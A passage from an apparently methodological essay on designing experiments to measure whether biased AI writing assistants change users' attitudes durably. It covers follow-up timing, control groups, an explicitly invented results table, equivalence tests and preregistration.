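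*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test on policy attitudes. British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with AI models instructed to argue for a position. After a month, 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect on their attitudes remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another.

In the 2026 study, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, or roughly 3 to 26 percent of the original effect. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate group talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser before deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence at the time, but when people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor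 the fundraisers' was detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues planned the study's main analyses in advance but not the follow-up.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. If an effect faded at a constant rate to 14 percent of its original size in ten months, about 82 percent would remain after one month, but the 2025 study found only about 40 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that researchers should schedule one follow-up within the first week or two.

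The conspiracy study is the exception. The chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points, and belief changed by an average of 0.03 points over the next two months (interval −2.24 to 2.31). These figures predate a correction to the data. Phelan explained in Science's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published data contained extraneous rows and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. The researchers posted the corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. It contains 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students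 reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he doesn't mention how long the effect lasted in theirs.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the chatbot was correcting a belief. It addressed the specific evidence each person had given for a theory, and someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false may have no reason to believe it again. An attitude to a policy rests on many considerations, and people keep hearing about both sides. Differences in the studies' participants and topics could also explain the results. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments after about two weeks, but its follow-up of 47 people is too small to settle how long changes in values last compared with changes in beliefs.

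### Why inline suggestions may last differently

People learn much more from a conversation with a chatbot than from autocomplete. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI gave about six replies averaging 294 words each, or around 1,750 words in total, and made about 37 checkable claims. A writer who sees ten autocomplete suggestions might read 240 words. She also mostly accepts points she already agrees with, though Bhat and colleagues note that the assistant chose which points she saw. She may finish with nothing new to remember, only a different sense of which points matter, and that could fade within days as the other points come back to mind.

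But the effect of suggestions may also last longer. Someone who argues with a chatbot knows it was trying to persuade her and can discount what it said, but if she works a suggestion into her own post and adds an example about her cousin, she may remember the argument as hers. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained answers they hadn't given, and some of the resulting shift in their attitudes remained a week later. A writer's post may also stay online, and she may have to defend it when people reply.

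Everyday use differs from both kinds of experiment because people receive suggestions repeatedly. Suppose each session with a biased assistant shifts a writer's attitude by 0.2 points, and 40 percent of any accumulated shift remains when she next writes about the issue. After many sessions, her total shift just after writing would level off at 0.2 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.33 points. The shift would fade if she stopped using the assistant, so it wouldn't count as durable attitude change, but while she kept using it she would rarely return to her original attitude. No experiment has tested whether repeated sessions add up like this. People might instead stop noticing the suggestions, or each session might add less than the one before.

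## Combining the measures in one study and reading the results

A single study can combine a baseline survey, a post-task survey, unassisted writing and a delayed follow-up. With standardized tests as the issue, it could run like this:

1. Two weeks before the writing task, participants answer four questions about standardized tests, mixed in with questions on other subjects.
2. When they return, a program randomly assigns each of them to a group. They write a public post on whether schools should use the tests.
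3. They answer some unrelated questions, then the same four questions about tests.
4. With any assistant switched off, they write an email about tests to a friend on the school board. Half of each group does this before step 3.
5. Four weeks later, they answer the four questions again and explain their view in a sentence or two. The researchers then tell them about the assistants' biases.

The short explanation in step 5 costs participants a minute and shows whether the assistant's phrases have lasted the month, which the email can't.

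The assistants need to stay the same during the study. *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of how well people reason alone after working with AI, used one version of a model throughout, with fixed settings and identical instructions for both AI groups, and logged every prompt and response. In a study of biased assistants, the instructions have to differ, but only in which side they tell the assistant to favour.

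### Which groups to include

The full design has five groups. One writes alone, one has an assistant that favours tests, one has an assistant that opposes them, and one has a balanced assistant. In the fifth, the static-text group, half the participants read a list of arguments for tests and half read a list of arguments against them, and then all of them write without suggestions.

Comparing people who used a biased assistant with people who wrote alone gives the total effect of using that assistant. Some of that effect may have nothing to do with bias, because any assistant interrupts writers and offers them polished sentences. The balanced assistant does both too, so a difference between its users and the biased assistant's users must come from the bias.

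The static-text condition shows how much of the effect comes from reading the arguments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used a similar condition as their only control. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some participants discussed an issue with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and others turned over cards that also favoured one side. Comparing the two groups measures what a conversation adds to reading, but not the whole shift, because the cards may have changed minds too. A study therefore also needs a group that sees no arguments.

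An assistant can favour one side without being told to. Bhat and colleagues point out that seemingly neutral models have political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. One solution is to have the program pick at random, before each suggestion, between the assistant that favours tests and the one that opposes them. Judges should then rate a sample of what participants saw, as they did for the biased assistants in the 2023 experiment. They should rate both the side each suggestion takes and its strength, since three strong arguments for tests and three weak ones against aren't balanced. Researchers should also check the suggestions shown to supporters and opponents separately, because an assistant that echoed each writer's view could have an average slant of zero while pushing the two sides apart.

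If money is short, the static-text condition is usually the first group to drop. Without it, the study can't show whether writing with suggestions changes attitudes more than reading the same arguments does.

The balanced assistant can be dropped next, provided both biased ones stay. Suppose people who write alone average 3.00 on a 1-to-5 scale, those whose assistant favours tests average 3.45, and those whose assistant opposes them average 2.75. The two assisted groups average 3.10 together, so having an assistant seems to add 0.10 points. Bias then shifts each group by 0.35 points, half the gap between them, towards its assistant's side. This calculation works only if the two assistants are equally one-sided and equally persuasive, which the study can't check directly without the balanced assistant.

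If researchers instead drop one of the biased assistants, they have no evidence on whether people are as easy to move in the other direction. If they drop the group that writes alone, they can still measure the effect of bias, but not how far users have moved from what they would have thought without an assistant. The cheapest useful study compares only the two biased assistants. The difference between them is about twice the effect of either, so the study needs roughly a quarter as many people per group, but it can't show whether both assistants moved people or only one did.

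### Four patterns in one data set

Suppose researchers ran the full study on four school issues, with different participants for each issue and 900 people per group completing every stage. The invented results below are differences between people whose assistant favoured the proposal and people with the balanced assistant. People who wrote alone had much the same results as those with the balanced assistant. Stance is scored from −1 to 1 and survey answers from 1 to 5. The phrases column gives the extra share of three-word sequences in the email that match the assistant's suggestions, in percentage points.

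| Issue | Stance of post | Post-task survey | Stance of email | Phrases in email | Survey after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized tests | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| School uniforms | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Less homework | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| Longer school year | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 0.05 points either side of the stance figures and 0.08 either side of the survey figures. (The survey figure assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline.)

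On the topic of standardized tests, people's posts shifted because they included the assistant's sentences, but their survey answers and messages to their friend were much the same as they would have been without the assistant. This pattern is expected when people adopt an assistant's wording without changing their attitudes.

On school uniforms, both the posts and the post-task survey answers shifted, but almost none of the shift remained after four weeks. The assistant changed the answers people gave that day, either through a demand effect or through a sincere change of mind that wore off. About half the shift in the posts remained in the emails, which suggests that people were doing more than choosing survey answers to please the researchers.

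When writing about homework, people kept using the assistant's phrases after their stance had returned to normal. The surveys and the stance of the emails show that the assistant had not persuaded them, but a researcher who only searched the emails for its phrases would conclude that it had.

The results on the school year are the best evidence of persuasion. In their emails, people argued for a longer year in words the assistant had not supplied, and the effect in the survey a month later was still 0.25 points (interval 0.17 to 0.33), down from 0.36. Researchers could call this durable attitude change if dropout was similar across the groups and people had seen no more suggestions on the subject.

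Real results may fit none of these rows. For example, the emails might still favor the assistant's position when neither survey shows a shift. People may then be staying consistent with their posts, so it would be premature to report a change in attitude. If a difference appears only after four weeks, it may be chance, or the assistant may have led some people to read more about the subject. Either way, the study would need repeating.

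### Supporting a claim of no attitude change

The shift of 0.02 points on standardized tests was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that attitudes stayed the same, though researchers often read such results that way. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76 to 85 percent of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that there was no effect.

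No study can show that a shift is exactly zero. What researchers can do is rule out shifts large enough to matter, using an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, called two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose a margin, which is the smallest shift they would care about. Suppose it is 0.12 points in either direction. They then test the estimate against each end of that range, dividing by its standard error, which is about 0.04 here:

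lower end: (0.02 + 0.12) / 0.04 = 3.5

upper end: (0.02 − 0.12) / 0.04 = −2.5

The first result has to be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. Both are, so the researchers can reject shifts of 0.12 points or more in either direction.

An easier way to reach the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error rate.) With 900 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, which is inside the margin. With 100 per group, it runs from −0.18 to 0.22, which is not entirely inside, so the result is inconclusive.

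Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend running an equivalence test alongside the usual significance test, so researchers can tell whether an effect is meaningful, negligible or unresolved. An effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. In a very large study, for example, a shift of 0.05 points with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.08 would be real but too small to matter by this margin.

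Choosing the margin is the hard part. Ideally it comes from a theory or from the consequences of being wrong. A shift of 0.12 points would result if 12 people in 100 moved one step towards the assistant's side and nobody else moved. That may be tolerable if the topic is school uniforms but too much if it is a close referendum.

When there is no such basis, Lakens describes a rule for replications, which is to use the effect that the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. The 2023 experiment had about 500 people per group, so the margin would be

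d = (1.96 − 0.44) × √(2/500) ≈ 0.10.

With a standard deviation of 1.2, a margin of d = 0.10 equals the 0.12 points used here. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* also uses d = 0.10, because it found no comparable earlier results to base a margin on. A margin of d = 0.20 would be too wide for writing assistants. The critical assistant in the 2023 experiment shifted survey answers by d = 0.19, so a large study could reproduce that effect and the margin would class it as negligible.

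Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because it can decide the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments involving AI advice, reports two non-significant effects and a declared margin of d = 0.20. The first effect, 0.015, passed the equivalence test. The second, −0.102, narrowly failed (p = 0.051) but would have passed with a margin of 0.25. The paper correctly calls the second result inconclusive.

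A narrower margin requires more participants. For an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test when the true effect is zero, Lakens gives 429 people per group for a margin of d = 0.2 and 1,713 for d = 0.1. Adjusting for a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the later answers would reduce the 1,713 to about 870. Researchers who can't recruit that many people can still test for an attitude shift, but they shouldn't plan to show that there is none.

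Individuals can also change even when the group passes the test. If a fifth of people moved one step towards the assistant's side and another fifth moved one step away, the average shift would be zero. Researchers should therefore check whether the assistant's users gave more varied answers than the control group, and look separately at people who supported the tests at baseline and those who opposed them.

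### Rules to register in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated plan for the analysis before collecting the data. It matters more than usual here because a study with two texts and three surveys gives researchers plenty of results to choose from. For the study above, the plan could contain these rules:

- The main comparison is between the biased assistants and the balanced one. It includes everyone assigned to them, even people who accepted no suggestions.
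- The main outcome is the average of the four attitude questions, adjusted for the baseline.
- There is an attitude shift if the 95 percent interval for the post-task survey lies wholly on the assistant's side of zero. There is no meaningful shift if the 90 percent interval lies inside ±0.12 points. If both are true, the shift is negligible, and if neither is, the result is unresolved.
- There is durable attitude change if the post-task survey shows a shift that isn't negligible and the four-week survey meets the same standard. A difference that appears only at four weeks is a lead for another study.
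- The researchers can report wording adoption without an attitude shift only if the assistant's words appear in the posts and the survey shows no meaningful shift. An unresolved survey result isn't enough.
- If reasonable assumptions about people who dropped out would change the four-week conclusion, that conclusion is unresolved.

Researchers can combine results from the two biased assistants by scoring each answer on how far it moves towards the assistant's side. If one assistant raises support for tests by 0.30 points and the other lowers it by 0.26, the average shift towards the assistant's side is 0.28, whereas the raw changes would nearly cancel out. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring movement towards or away from the AI's stance in studies of AI influence generally.

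Naming one main outcome in advance matters because related measures can disagree. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. The AI summaries changed their attitudes, intentions and support for policies, but putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened only the effect on attitudes. A researcher who chose the main outcome after seeing these results could have reported either that position matters or that it doesn't.

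Researchers should say so when they depart from a planned analysis. Röttger and colleagues preregistered all five of their studies of AI-assisted political writing. They had planned to analyse how much writers changed the AI's paragraphs, but edits were so rare and small that they instead analysed whether writers made any edit. They disclosed the change and reported the planned measure in their supplement, so readers can check whether the switch affected the results.

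### Judging the assistant by its effects on users

The same study can test an ordinary product if one group writes with it. If that group's posts favour standardized tests more than posts written with the balanced assistant, the product leans towards the tests relative to that assistant, even if the surveys show that nobody changed their mind. In the invented data on standardized tests, a company could truthfully say that its users' attitudes hadn't changed, but its assistant would still have added arguments for the tests to their posts.

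The reverse doesn't hold, because an assistant can be biased and leave the average post unchanged. Writers may reject its suggestions, or its effects on different people may cancel out. Suppose supporters of tests would score 0.5 writing alone and opponents −0.5. An assistant could make both groups more extreme, at 0.7 and −0.7, or more neutral, at 0.2 and −0.2. If the groups are the same size, the average stays at zero either way. The shift toward neutral is realistic, since Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on a model, although those people had chosen to do so. An assistant can also change which topics people write about without changing the side they take.

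Researchers would have to do three things before calling an assistant neutral: examine both its suggestions and its users' texts, check supporters and opponents separately, and show with an equivalence test that any lean is small. Even then, the conclusion would cover only the issues and people they tested. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they studied had different effects in public policy, finance and health, and in different countries.

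Looking at the suggestions alone isn't enough either. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. A suggestion that looks blatant to a judge may put writers off, while a mild one may end up in their text without anyone noticing.

### When only logs or published text are available

Most people who want to know how writing assistants affect opinions can't run such a study. A company may have usage logs, and outsiders may have only what people publish.

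Researchers can use logs of suggestions and keystrokes to see what the assistant offered, what people accepted and how much of each text came from it. Judges can rate the suggestions for bias. If the company running the assistant randomly assigned users to two versions of it, as companies often do when testing features, comparing the two groups' texts would show which version influenced the writing. If the company later switched the assistant off for a random sample of both groups, their unassisted texts would show whether the stance or the phrases had carried over.

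None of this shows what users think, since people accept suggestions for many reasons besides being persuaded. A user who stops accepting them could have changed her mind about the tests or grown tired of the assistant. The company could measure users' attitudes by inviting a random sample of each group to take a survey that appears unrelated to the assistant. It has already done most of the work by randomly assigning users to the groups.

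Published text supports weaker conclusions. It can show that posts on an issue have become more favourable, or that a phrase typical of AI has spread. But the news may have changed people's views, and different people may be posting from one year to the next. Software that identifies AI-written text makes mistakes, and it can't distinguish a writer who copied a model's argument from one who asked a model to write up her own.

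According to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, AI wrote or heavily edited 21 percent of the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance, and scored papers one point higher on average, than human-written reviews did. They go further than these differences and conclude that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw.

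The difference in the reviews matters whatever caused it, because reviews help decide which papers get published. But it doesn't show that AI changed the reviewers' opinions, because they chose whether to use it. Generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and some may have settled on a score before asking a model to write the justification. Comparing reviews of the same paper would rule out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. To test whether AI changes reviewers' opinions, the conference could ask them for a private score after they read a paper, randomly decide who may use AI to write the review, and then ask for the score again.
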